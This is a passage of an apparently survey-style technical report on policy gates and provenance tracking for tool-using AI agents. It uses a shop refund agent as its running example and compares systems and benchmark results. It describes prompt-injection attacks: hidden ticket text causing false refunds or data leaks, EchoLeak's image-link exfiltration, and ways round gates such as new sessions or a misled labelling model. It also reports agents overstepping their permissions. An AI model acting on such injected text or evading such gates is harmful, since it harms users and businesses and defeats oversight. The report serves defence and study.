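The shop therefore needs both sets of rules and should run only the calls that pass both. In *Agenra*, every action likewise needs permission from both the user's list and a separate list set by the application, and actions are counted separately for each list. If the user permits two emails but the application permits one, the gate blocks the second.

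The general rules matter even more because the shop's customer may be the attacker. Sapien assumes that the request comes from the real user and doesn't check whether the request is acceptable. If the customer writes a ticket requesting a $4,900 refund to a new card, openly or in hidden text, the generator may write a policy that permits it, and only the general rules would stop the refund. The task policy is more useful when the customer is honest but the model confuses two orders, or when the agent reads misleading text from someone else, such as a forwarded courier email. It protects against the misleading email only if the shop keeps that email out of the generator's input.

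### What Sapien's tests found

*Sapien* reports tests on two benchmarks. AgentDojo has 97 mostly short tasks in areas such as banking, travel and office work. Toolathlon has 108 longer tasks and more than 600 tools. The comparison policy was a plain list of permitted tools, which a model also wrote for each task.

The security test assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent, and checked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that achieved the attacker's goal. It also assumed that every yes-or-no question to a model returned the answer the attacker wanted. This is stricter than planting malicious text and counting how often the agent obeys it, because the agent's own resistance doesn't improve the result. The AgentDojo figures cover four models, and the Toolathlon figures come from the full test with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

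| Measure | AgentDojo | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks tested | 949 | 212 |
| Attacks that Sapien's policies ruled out | 93.2–95.2% | 64.6% |
| Attacks that the tool lists ruled out | 82.7–86.8% | 32.4% |
| Tasks completed with Sapien, compared with no policy | 1–5 fewer out of 97 | Success rate within 4% |
| Calls that Sapien denied per task | 0.14 | 2.16 |
| Average time per task with Sapien | 66–144 s | 679 s |
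| Average time per task with no policy | 12–62 s | 548 s |

An attacker in full control could therefore still succeed in about 5% to 7% of the AgentDojo cases and 35% of the Toolathlon cases. The Toolathlon attacks were harder to stop because they misused tools that the task needed, much as a wrong refund uses the same tool as a correct one. The tool list is a fairly weak baseline in such cases, and Sapien's generator got a second call to correct its output, which the tool list's generator didn't get.

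More than 80% of the remaining attacks on each benchmark depended on the meaning of content, such as false statements in a file the agent was supposed to write. On Toolathlon, the other 16% succeeded because the generator wrote a looser policy than it could have, such as one that limited the agent to a folder when the task needed only one file.

The study doesn't give a separate rate for false denials. The denials in the table come from runs without an attacker, so each was either a false alarm or a block on the agent's own mistake. On Toolathlon, the agent got past 84% of them within one retry. On AgentDojo, the agent made an allowed call after only 17 of 54 denials, and 11 of the 20 task runs with a denial failed. Some causes were trivial. One policy required "London Luxury Hotel", the name in the user's request, but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury".

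The checks take less than a millisecond when they don't involve a model. Writing the policy took 43 to 100 seconds on average for the AgentDojo tasks, which is acceptable for an emailed ticket but slow for a live chat. *Sapien* suggests reusing policy templates for similar tasks. The shop's refund requests are so alike that one template, with blanks for the order and amount, could cover most of them.

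### The forerunners, Conseca and Progent

Sapien builds on Conseca, a Google prototype that Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) presented in *Contextual Agent Security*. Conseca's generator reads the request and any context the developer has marked as trusted, such as the names of the user's files. It writes conditions for each tool, with a short reason for each, and code checks every call against the conditions. The conditions apply to one call at a time, so they can't require a refund to match a record the agent looked up earlier.

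Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 file and email tasks with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The agent completed 12.0 tasks on average with Conseca and 14.0 with no policy. It completed none under a fixed policy that forbade all changes and 12.2 under one that forbade only deletion. They also planted an email with instructions to forward messages about security problems. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. The test used 20 invented tasks and one planted email, so it shows that the idea can work but gives little evidence of how often it fails.

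*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) lets a model revise the policy as the agent learns more. In the first version of the paper, Progent reduced the success rate of attacks from 41.2% to 2.2% on AgentDojo and from 70.3% to 7.3% on ASB, another benchmark of attacks on agents. These attacks targeted an ordinary agent using GPT-4o, so the rates aren't comparable with Sapien's figures for an agent under an attacker's full control.

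A later version of Progent uses a solver, as Cedar's analysis tools do, to check whether a revised policy permits any call that the old one didn't. If it doesn't, the change takes effect automatically. Otherwise the change needs approval, either from a person or through a setting chosen in advance. After the shop's agent looks up order 1047, Progent could restrict refunds to the original card without approval, but it would need approval to allow a refund for order 1031. In the tests, only 6% of changes widened the policy. Without any revisions, the first policy reduced attack success from 39.9% to 2.5%.

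This safeguard depends on how strict the first policy is. If that policy allows payments to anyone, misleading text could get the model to restrict payments to the attacker's account, and the solver would accept the change because it adds no new permission.

Progent also applies a developer's fixed rules before the task's rules, and if a fixed rule explicitly allows a call, Progent runs it without checking the task's rules. If the shop copied its general permission for refunds into the fixed rules, the mistaken refund on order 1031 would go through. To prevent this, the shop would have to write its fixed rules as prohibitions and leave permissions to the task's rules.

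Later tests by other researchers found that Progent reduced usefulness more than Shi and colleagues had found. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 114 simulated retail tasks, including returns and exchanges. Task success fell from 87.7% to 63.2% with one model, from 67.5% to 50.0% with a second and from 80.7% to 57.9% with a third. On 50 airline tasks, one model did better, one did the same and one did worse. Wang and colleagues were testing Progent against their own system, but *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) also found a sharp drop when agents had more tools to choose from.

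### The objection to policies written by a model

If a model writes the policy, the engine enforces it deterministically, but the policy itself may be wrong. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) reports that a model translating written access rules into Rego in a single attempt mistranslated 62.5% of the rules meant to deny access. It also left the ownership condition out of 60% of the rules that depended on who owned a record. The same omission in the shop's policy would let one customer's request lead to a refund on another customer's order. The single attempt was the baseline for a more careful method, so these figures don't show the best that models can do.

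Accuracy also depends on how much the model has to guess. In *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability* (2026), fifteen models decided where data from various tools could go. The three frontier models granted too much access in 27 of 57 decisions when they had only the tools' descriptions, and in none of the 57 when they also had the exact policy. The smaller models still made many mistakes even when they had the policy.

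Defenders of this approach reply that writing a policy is much safer than running the agent, because the generator does one limited job and reads only trusted text. An attacker who plants instructions in an email or a web page therefore can't reach it. This protection depends on which text the developer trusts. Tsai and Bagdasarian point out that even an email address can be long enough to contain instructions. Tool documentation from an outside company needs the same care.

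People can also inspect the policy before the agent starts. Conseca can ask the user to approve it, with a plain-language reason for each condition. But the model writes the reasons too, so someone still has to check that they match the conditions. The shop could instead use ordinary code to turn the policy into a sentence, such as "Refund $18.50 for order 1047 to the original card", and ask the customer to confirm it.

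Fixed rules limit the damage from any remaining mistakes. If the generator leaves out the amount, the shop still can't refund more than the order's price. The reply is therefore convincing when the request is clear and possible losses are capped at a low amount. It is weaker when the request is vague, changes during the task or refers to instructions elsewhere.

#### Vague requests

If the user asks an agent to "reply to Bob" and the inbox has messages from two people called Bob, Sapien permits a reply to either. An attacker could pose as the second Bob. A request to "handle my inbox" is even vaguer, so the policy the generator writes from it may permit almost anything.

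Agents overstep more often when requests are unclear. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) found that agents made unauthorised changes visible to people outside the system at a rate of 27.3% on tasks with ambiguous requests, compared with 2.0% on tasks with other kinds of trap. A policy generator given the same ambiguous request also has to guess what the user meant, and if it allows every reading, the gate won't catch the agent acting on the wrong one.

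Code can settle some of these cases. If the customer asks for a refund on "my latest order", the request identifies the order without giving its number. Palumbo and colleagues describe a policy in which code takes the selection rule from the user's request, applies it to the actual list and requires the agent's choice to match. The shop's code could do the same by sorting the customer's orders by date. But if a customer wants a refund for "the mug" and has bought two, the shop has to ask which one. *Sapien* leaves detecting such ambiguity to future work.

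#### Tasks that change midway

If the customer writes again to say that the mug was in order 1031, the policy from the first message will permit the wrong refund and block the right one. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) builds test conversations in which the user replaces a detail, as here, or withdraws a request.

The shop could discard the old policy and generate another from the corrected request. That works if the agent hasn't acted yet. If the agent has already refunded order 1047, a new policy with no record of that refund would permit a second one. The general rules wouldn't stop it, because each refund is within the price of its own order.

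Wang and colleagues' system instead records each permission along with the instructions and facts it depends on. In their example, a user is booking flights for two passengers and changes the date for one of them. The system withdraws permission for that passenger's flight but keeps the other's. If the new flight costs $120 and the user had set a limit of $100, the system asks the user only about that limit.

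In airline and retail tests, the number of task runs with an unsafe change fell from 75 to 8 across three models, and task success stayed about the same or improved in most cases. In a separate controlled test, permissions or facts changed just before an action, and the user would supply at most four missing items. The system completed 91.7% of these cases safely. Asking for every approval again completed only 25%, because it reached the four-item limit, and reusing old approvals without checking for changes also completed 25% safely. The users were simulated, and the method requires developers to specify correctly what each permission depends on.

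#### Instructions in a document

Dana might ask the agent to process the refunds on today's returns sheet from the warehouse. The order numbers are in the sheet, so a policy generator that reads only Dana's request can't include them in the policy. Tsai and Bagdasarian describe this as a basic limit of Conseca and give the example of a user who asks the agent to carry out the tasks in a manager's email.

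Sapien handles such requests by deferring part of the policy. The first policy only lets the agent read the sheet. The generator then reads the sheet and writes rules for the refunds on it. In an AgentDojo task with an emailed to-do list, this approach let the agent reply only to the list's sender. The task had failed under the plain tool list, which banned email altogether.

The generator now reads text that an attacker may have changed. *Sapien* argues that Dana has delegated the decision to the sheet, and that anyone who can edit it could add a false refund without tricking a model. That is true, but misleading text could also make the generator permit actions that have nothing to do with refunds. Sapien's security test therefore treats a deferred part as permitting every call if an attacker controls the text it depends on. If the sheet has fixed columns, the shop can avoid this risk by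 using ordinary code to copy the order numbers and amounts into the record of intent. A false row could then cause an undeserved refund, but only within the limits of the general rules.

Some useful instructions come from sources that the user never mentioned, such as a notice on a checkout page that visitors must log in first. Li and colleagues built 60 tasks that all include helpful instructions from third parties and require the agent to change its plan along the way. They found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require such changes, so good results on AgentDojo may overstate how well a policy written at the start works. They tested ten defences on their own tasks and judged almost all of them either insecure or too restrictive. Sapien came later and may do better, but a deferred part helps only if the generator can tell from the request where the instructions will be.

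Google's design for Chrome lets an agent gain permissions during a task. When the agent wants to open a new website, a separate check decides whether the site is relevant to the user's request. According to Parker, this check doesn't read untrusted web content, so a malicious page can't influence it directly. The design lets the agent follow useful links that nobody foresaw, but access depends on a model's judgement each time.

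## Rules about where data came from and what was done before

Some harmful calls look harmless on their own. Suppose an attacker submits a ticket with hidden instructions for the shop's agent to look up order 1052, which belongs to another customer, and email the record to an address in the ticket. The email is harmful because the address came from the attacker, but a rule that checks only the address's format would allow it.

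Refunds can cause a similar problem. Suppose a customer has thirty old orders that cost $60 each, and hidden text in their ticket leads the agent to refund all of them. Each refund goes to the original card, doesn't exceed the order's price and is well below the shop's $200 approval threshold, but together they cost the shop $1,800.

In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Brooker (2026) argues for deterministic limits outside the agent. His example is a policy that refunds can't exceed the purchase price and that each order gets only one refund. But the Cedar rule he prints identifies the agent, the tool and the gateway, and then checks only that the amount is below $500. A single call doesn't show how many refunds came before it, so the gate needs a record of earlier calls. To stop the email, it needs a record of where the address came from.

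### How labels spread

Provenance is a record of where a piece of data came from. Code labels each piece of data as it arrives, for instance marking tickets as untrusted and order records as sensitive, and copies the labels to everything derived from that data. Rules then check the labels before a tool call runs.

An event, such as a message or a tool call, is tainted if untrusted input may have influenced it. Let U(e) mean that event e is untrusted input, and D(e, d) that e depends on an earlier event d. Then the rule for taint, T, is:

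```
T(e)  ⇔  U(e)  or  there is an event d with D(e, d) and T(d)
```

The rule refers to itself, so taint passes along a chain of any length. Palumbo and colleagues write it in Datalog, add a matching pair of rules for sensitive data, and combine the two labels in a prohibition. With slightly different names, their policy is:

```
Tainted(e) :- Untrusted(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).

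Secret(e) :- Sensitive(e).
Secret(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Secret(d).

Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), Secret(a).
```

The attacker's ticket leads to these events:

| Event | Depends on | Tainted | Sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The ticket arrives | Nothing earlier | Yes, because of its source | No |
| 2. The model calls `lookup_order` for order 1052 | 1 | Yes, from 1 | No |
| 3. The database returns the record | 2 | Yes, from 2 | Yes, because of its source |
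| 4. The model calls `send_email` | 1, 2 and 3 | Yes, from all three | Yes, from 3 |

The gate blocks the email because it has both labels and would go outside the shop. The gate doesn't have to recognise the hidden text as an attack, so rewording the text doesn't help the attacker. The agent could still email the shop's public returns policy to someone who asked for it, as long as it hadn't read anything sensitive first.

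### A leak without a forbidden action

In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and files. The attacker only had to send an employee an email containing instructions for the model. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, it could retrieve that email along with confidential documents. It could then include an image link in its reply, with confidential data in the link's web address. The employee's browser would load the image automatically, sending the data to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had not affected any customers.

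A list of forbidden actions would have done little to stop EchoLeak, because Copilot's job is to read emails, search documents and write replies, and an image in a reply is normally harmless. The harm came from data flowing from confidential documents to an address an outsider had chosen.

One of Palumbo and colleagues' rules covers a similar flow. If an agent has read untrusted content, it can't open a web address unless the address comes from the user or another trusted source. The rule makes an exception if the user asked the agent to browse and the address doesn't carry data from the agent's context. The rule could have stopped EchoLeak, but only if the gate had treated loading an image as an outgoing request. The data left through a reply, so a gate that checks only tool calls would have missed it.

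### CaMeL and FIDES

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, builds provenance tracking into the agent itself. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. A second model, which can't call tools, extracts values from emails and documents. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks rules before each tool call. Text hidden in an email or document can change a value, such as an address, but it can't add a step to the program.

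The drawback is that the first model has to write the program without reading any of the data. In its developers' tests, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, measured a much larger loss when they adapted CaMeL to their own tests. Across four models, agents using CaMeL completed 18% to 31% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 65% to 88% without a defence. Much of that gap may come from the adaptation. Agents using CaMeL also completed none of the AgentDyn tasks, which is less surprising because an agent can't plan them fully in advance.

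Microsoft's FIDES gives each value an integrity label, which records whether its source is trustworthy, and a confidentiality label, which records who may receive it. Palumbo and colleagues summarise its policy as two rules. The agent can't take a consequential action while its context contains untrusted content, and it can't send confidential content to a destination that isn't cleared for it. FIDES can also hide a tool's result from the model that plans the work and reveal it only when necessary.

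The shop needs the rule about destinations even if it trusts the address. An attacker with an account could ask for the record of another customer's order, order 1052, to be sent to the attacker's own registered address. That address is a legitimate destination only for records of the attacker's own orders.

### The event graph in PCAS

Palumbo and colleagues designed a monitor that works with existing agents. In February 2026 they called it PCAS (Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems), and they later renamed it FORGE. The monitor records every message, tool call and tool result in a graph, with an arrow from each event to any later event that may depend on it.

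The monitor can't determine which sentence in a model's input led to a particular call, so PCAS treats each model output as dependent on every message the model received. A missing arrow could hide an attack. Palumbo and colleagues consider extra arrows safe because they lead to more refusals. That is true of prohibitions like the one on emails, but if a rule permits an action that depends on an approval, an extra arrow could connect the action to an approval for something else and cause the monitor to allow it.

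A graph is more precise than a chronological log when several agents work at once. If one agent reads an attacker's ticket and another then emails a supplier, the graph shows whether any chain of messages connects the two events, while the log shows only their order.

When an agent proposes a call, the reference monitor takes these steps:

1. It holds the call and identifies the message that led to it.
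2. It waits until its copy of the graph includes every earlier event that the call depends on.
3. It collects facts about the call, the verified identity behind it and the relevant part of the graph.
4. It works out everything that follows from these facts and the rules.
5. It refuses the call if a denial follows. If only a permission follows, it runs the call. If neither follows, it applies the operator's default.

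Without the wait in step 2, a call could run before the graph showed that it depended on an untrusted document.

Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that PCAS blocks every call the policy denies, provided that every relevant action goes through its monitor and the recorded facts are accurate. PCAS attaches to several agent frameworks and two common libraries for web requests, so code that opens a raw network connection bypasses it.

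In one test, an agent had to summarise a document containing instructions to email top-secret files to an outsider. With only a prompt that warned against leaks, the agent sent the files in all five runs. With either a taint rule like the one above or a rule based on security clearances, it never sent them. It still completed a harmless summary and email in every run, but the average time rose from 5.3 seconds to between 7.6 and 11.1.

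A larger test used simulated customer-service work and three models, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Average task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. However, Gemini's success on airline tasks fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. Gains were largest on tasks where the gate had blocked something, which suggests that agents often used the refusal to correct their mistake.

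*Before the Tool Call* cites an earlier result that PCAS raised policy compliance from 48% to 93%, with no violations in the monitored runs. The remaining 7% presumably reflects something other than violations, such as unfinished tasks.

### When nearly everything counts as untrusted

The taint rule on emails would also stop the shop's agent from confirming refunds. Like the attacker's email, a confirmation goes outside the shop, depends on a ticket and uses the order record. With this over-labelling, every call the agent makes in a conversation after reading one untrusted document is tainted, so the label no longer separates attacks from ordinary work.

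Palumbo and colleagues therefore wrote a second policy that checks where individual arguments came from. It allows a tainted message if the destination appears in the user's request or in a trusted record. Code searches those sources for the address, so the policy doesn't rely on the model's explanation of where the address came from. If the shop used the customer's account as the trusted record, the policy would allow a confirmation to the customer's registered address but block an email to an address in hidden text.

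The policy also requires that the user asked for that kind of action, such as a deletion, and usually that they authorised the specific target. These rules can have subtle gaps. For example, a call with no destination passes a check on every destination, so a separate rule has to refuse it.

Another gap appears when a user asks the agent to delete the largest file. Code can check the agent's choice against a list of files, but if the agent deletes that file and lists the folder again, a different file is now the largest, and the original rule would allow the agent to delete it too. Palumbo and colleagues closed this gap by refusing the deletion if any list in the conversation shows a different file as the largest.

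They compared the policies by running the whole AgentDojo benchmark five times with a GPT-4o agent. In the version shown here, the program repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which is itself a simple defence.

| Added defence | Normal tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| A list of permitted tools, chosen by a model | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
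| FIDES's two rules | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.3% |
| Checks on individual arguments | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.2% |

Checking individual arguments let the agent complete nearly twice as many tasks as FIDES's rules did, with about the same protection. The agent still completed about a quarter fewer normal tasks than it did without the checks. The comparison puts FIDES at a disadvantage, because Palumbo and colleagues put its rules into an ordinary agent without the planner that hides untrusted text.

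The few attacks that still worked under the last two policies needed no tool call. Hidden text led the agent to recommend the attacker's hotel in its final reply, which the monitor didn't check.

### ActGov and labels from a model

Searching trusted records for an exact value works for email addresses but not for everything. A user may write "next Friday" where the tool call needs a date, or ask for half of an amount that appears in an invoice.

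ActGov (Zhang et al., September 2026) uses a model to label such values. The model answers narrow questions with a fixed set of possible answers, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source. Ordinary code supplies other facts, such as whether the task permits the tool. Fixed rules then combine the answers and facts into a verdict.

Another model drafts the rules in advance from tool descriptions, normal tasks and examples of successful attacks. A solver searches for any combination of labels and facts under which the rules would break a stated safety requirement. If it finds one, the model revises the rules. Administrators review the final version before anyone uses it.

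Zhang and colleagues developed the rules on half of each benchmark's attack cases and tested them on the other half, using four models as agents:

| | AgentDojo, no defence | AgentDojo, ActGov | AgentDyn, no defence | AgentDyn, ActGov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal tasks completed | 65–88% | 61–76% | 47–77% | 43–67% |
| Attacks that succeeded | 3.1–6.9% | 0% | 3.6–11.1% | 0.4–0.7% |

These are good results, but the rules don't transfer well. When Zhang and colleagues used the AgentDojo rules on AgentDyn with one of the models, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 10% of tasks, compared with 60% under AgentDyn's own rules. A company that gives its agent a new set of tools would probably need new rules.

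The solver's proof covers the rules but not the labels, so its guarantee that a forbidden call won't run holds only if the labels are right. If hidden text causes the labelling model to mark the attacker's address as coming from the customer, the gate will correctly apply its rules to a false label and allow the email.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that labelling relies on the model's understanding of language. Narrow questions leave less room for error, but the model still has to judge text that an attacker may have written. The reported tests used attacks that try to mislead the agent, and attacks written specifically to mislead the labelling model would be a harder test.

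Rules that use only facts from code still work when the model's labels are wrong. If the task doesn't permit emails, fooling the labelling model won't get one sent. The shop could keep its address check in code and use the model's labels only to refuse additional calls.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) treats labels as probabilities instead of certainties. It assigns a probability to each basic fact and uses a dependency graph to calculate the probabilities for outgoing data. For example, if an email uses two documents that each have an independent 10% chance of being sensitive, the chance that at least one is sensitive is 1 − 0.9² = 19%.

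An operator can use such a figure to set a threshold for refusing calls or asking a person. The figure is less reliable against an attacker, who can deliberately write text that the model mislabels, so an error rate measured on ordinary documents would be too low.

### Counters and required order

Labels can't stop the thirty refunds, because every card and order number matches the shop's records. The shop needs a limit on total refunds, such as $500 per customer per day, which the refund service can enforce just as it enforces the cap on each order.

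Other rules require one step to happen before another. Palumbo and colleagues tested such a rule on a system of five agents that assesses drug side effects. One agent needed a supervisor's approval before it could fetch drug information from the US Food and Drug Administration. It made 40 unapproved requests in 15 runs without enforcement, but none went through with enforcement, because the gate blocked each attempt and returned an instruction to get approval first. The system answered correctly in all 15 runs either way, but enforcement raised the average time from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds.

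The rule accepted only approvals from the agent's current session, so an old approval couldn't justify a new request. Timing also matters when a coding agent has to run a security scan before publishing code. If the agent edits a file after the scan, the scan no longer covers the code it will publish, so Palumbo and colleagues' rule requires a scan after every recent edit.

### Amazon's temporal policies

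In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an open-source language for rules about an agent's earlier actions. AgentCore supports these rules as "temporal policies". Every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy, so a company can add these rules without rewriting its existing policies.

According to AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, AgentCore records up to three kinds of event for each action: a request, a response if the tool succeeds, and an error if the tool fails or a policy denies the call. Based on one of AWS's examples, the shop could limit refunds to $500 in 24 hours like this, with the gateway's name shortened:

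```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Shop___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway"
)
when temporal {
  exists (spent: Long).
    (sum cents for (cents: Long), (p: Timepoint). where
      (formerly within 24h
        (AgentCore::Action::"Shop___issue_refund"::request{
          eventResource: resource, input.cents: cents
        } && tp(p)))) == spent
    && spent > 50000
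};
```

The rule adds up the amounts, in cents, of all refund requests from the past 24 hours, including the current one. The agent could refund eight of the $60 orders, but the ninth would exceed the limit, so the shop would lose $480 instead of $1,800.

Temporal policies can also make an approval work only once, by permitting a refund only if no other refund has finished since the approval. Another of AWS's examples uses a simple form of provenance, where an agent can transfer money only to an account number that an earlier lookup returned. This prevents transfers to an account number the model invented, but it may not prevent them if hidden text first tells the agent to look up the attacker's account.

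#### Requests and responses

Rules about totals can fail when calls overlap. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes AWS's example of three $2,000 transfers that arrive together under a $5,000 cap. A rule that adds up responses allows all three, because none has finished yet. A rule that adds up requests refuses the third. If the shop adds up requests, though, a refund that the payment provider rejects still counts towards the limit.

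#### Limits that end with the session

AgentCore keeps a separate history for each session, and the program that calls the gateway chooses the session's identifier. If the shop starts a new session for every ticket, an attacker can send thirty tickets and get a $60 refund from each, and no session reaches the $500 limit. AWS warns that limiting the number of calls in a session isn't a security control against a caller who can start a new session.

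AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that adding or changing a temporal policy also restarts histories, because it ends the active sessions and their replacements start with an empty history. A rule can look back at most 24 hours, so a thief who took $480 every day would stay within the limit. The shop should therefore enforce its financial limits in the refund service, with totals for each customer and for the whole shop, and use temporal policies mainly to control the order of steps within a task.

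#### Mistakes in rules about history

InfoQ reports that AWS made Dogwood a separate language because Cedar's automated analysis doesn't work on temporal conditions. People therefore have to find more of the mistakes in those conditions themselves.

HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a copy of an AWS tutorial, contains two such mistakes. One rule is supposed to stop an investment agent from trading after 15 minutes without contact from its human adviser, but as printed it permits trades only when the adviser has not been in contact within the past 15 minutes. Another is supposed to cap total trades at $60,000, but it adds up a cost field from price lookups instead of the trades. Testing each rule with one call that should pass and one that should fail would reveal both errors.

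The event log can be wrong too. InfoQ notes that operators need trustworthy timestamps, proof of where each event came from, and durable storage that keeps customers' histories separate. The first open-source interpreter for Dogwood was meant only for exploring and testing the language, but AWS has since introduced a local engine for it and an agent sandbox that uses it. A company that runs its own engine has to protect the log as carefully as the rules, because anyone who can delete earlier refunds from the log can reset the total.

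## Turning written policy into rules, and what the gates achieve in tests

Most organisations already have policies, but they are written in prose. An airline's handbook might contain the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", and someone has to turn it into a condition that a policy engine can check. That person has to judge, for example, whether a passenger who keeps the same flights but pays for a better cabin is making a modification.

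A programmer can write each check by hand. A language model can instead read the policy and judge every call as it arrives. Or a model can translate the policy into rules once, in advance, for ordinary code to enforce. Researchers have tested all three approaches on the same benchmark.

### Tau-bench

*τ-bench* (2024), usually written tau-bench, simulates a customer-service desk. The agent receives a written policy, a database and a set of tools. A second language model plays the customer and can't see the agent's tool calls. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the state it should be in. The current version, τ²-bench, has 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks and 114 telecom tasks.

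Some of the tools enforce the policy themselves, for example by returning an error if the agent enters a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. Other tools carry out any correctly formatted call. The airline's policy sets a free baggage allowance for each type of customer, but the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters, and nothing in the conversation shows when that number is wrong.

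The score can also miss violations. An agent that processes a return without first getting the customer's confirmation has broken the policy, but it still passes if the database ends up correct.

### Four checks written by hand

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, wrote four checks for the airline tasks. Each one reads the proposed call and the current database, without using a model:

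- **Cancellation:** the fare, booking time, insurance and flights already taken must allow it.
- **Baggage:** the agent can't remove bags or charge the wrong amount for them.
- **Passengers:** the number of passengers can't change.
- **Reading first:** the agent must have looked up a record before changing it.

With GPT-4o mini, an old and cheap model, the agent's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, a gain of 12.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 21.2). A repeat with three times as many runs found a gain of 12.3 points. With GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but this result is much less certain because the interval for the gain is 0.4 to 20.8 points and nobody repeated the test.

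Refusing calls helps an agent finish its work. Suppose a customer asks to cancel a ticket that the policy doesn't let them cancel. Without a gate, the tool cancels it, the database is wrong, and the agent fails the task without receiving any error. In Reddy and colleagues' tests, 78% of the cheap model's failures were silent errors of this kind. A gate blocks the call and tells the agent why, so the reservation stays as it was and the agent can explain the refusal to the customer.

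In one task, the customer gives false information to get a forbidden cancellation. Agents with the gate handled it correctly in all 16 runs, while agents without it succeeded at most once in 16. The check uses the booking record, so the customer's claims don't affect the result.

Most of the improvement came on the 26 tasks where the gate refused something, and success on those rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance.

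Reddy and colleagues also counted how often each check was right, by comparing the refused calls with the benchmark's own solutions:

| Check | Refusals | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | 0 |
| Reading first | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | 40 |
| Passengers | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The cancellation check was the only one whose removal lowered the success rate. The baggage check was just as deterministic, but it was wrong 40 times out of 42.

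An agent can still fail a task after the gate correctly refuses a call. In one case the agent kept getting the same refusal and failed all five runs. GPT-5.2 did worse with the gate than without it on three tasks in which the gate refused calls. The gate also didn't help in retail, where the tools already enforce many of the rules. Success on eight retail tasks fell from 62.5% to 57.8%. The drop could be chance, although a bug in the gate did block some corrected calls that the tools would have accepted.

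The gain may well be smaller in other settings. Reddy and colleagues tested the checks on the same tasks throughout, holding back no fresh ones. Their gate also fails open, so a call runs if its check crashes. Part of the gain may come from the explanation the agent receives with each refusal.

Sankar and colleagues found no such gain. A model drafted their 45 rules for the airline, retail and telecom tasks, and people corrected them. The gate blocked every call that broke the rules, but task success was 70.9% with it and 72.7% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Ungated agents made forbidden changes in only about 28 of 1,390 conversations, so the gate had little damage to prevent.

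### A checklist that a model enforces

In *PolicyGuard*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) argue that checks on a call's arguments miss most of a typical policy. They found that 29 of the 43 requirements in the airline policy depend on the conversation or on earlier tool results. For example, the agent must offer insurance and get the customer's explicit confirmation before it books a flight, but the booking call looks the same whether or not the agent has done so.

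PolicyGuard therefore keeps a model in the gate. A model first turns the policy into a checklist for each tool. Before each change to the database, a verifier model reads the conversation, the policy and the checklist, and marks each requirement as met or not met. It then allows the call, or blocks it and tells the agent what is missing.

Kang and colleagues compared this with ToolGuard, which compiles a policy into Python checks that don't read the conversation. The table shows the share of airline tasks each agent completed in all four runs.

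| Agent's model | No guard | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

Several of the differences for individual models could be due to chance, but the pooled results support an improvement with PolicyGuard. ToolGuard lowered success for two of the three models because it blocked too many legitimate changes.

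This is good evidence against checks that ignore the conversation, but a deterministic gate doesn't have to ignore it. If the customer confirms a booking by pressing a button, application code can record that as a fact for the rules to use. Offers and agreements made in free text are harder to record this way, and a model has an advantage there.

Simple tricks can still mislead the verifier. Kang and colleagues tried three, including a customer's false claim that a supervisor had approved the request, on the 24 tasks in which the agent should refuse. Without the tricks, agents with PolicyGuard got every task right in all four runs. With the tricks, they got between 87.5% and 95.8% right, still better than without a guard.

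Adding examples to a written policy can also make it easier to apply correctly. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, had models apply 28 rules to synthetic tool calls, with and without examples of what each rule does and doesn't cover. With the examples, one model caught 98.2% of violations, compared with 89.3% without them, and it needlessly interrupted 4.8% of harmless actions, compared with 30.6%. Beno works for Agent Approve, and the test did not cover rules written in code. But a programmer who has to decide whether a cabin upgrade is a "modification" needs the same kind of examples and can reuse them as test cases.

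### NOMOS and automatic compilation

NOMOS, from the company Corners, uses a model to write the rules but not to enforce them. It works in four steps:

1. Code splits the policy document into clauses.
2. A model proposes rules for each clause, and does this five times. It can only complete the phrase "block when", using a condition from a fixed list, and name the tools that the rule covers.
3. Code compares each proposed rule with the tools' definitions, and repairs or rejects the faulty ones.
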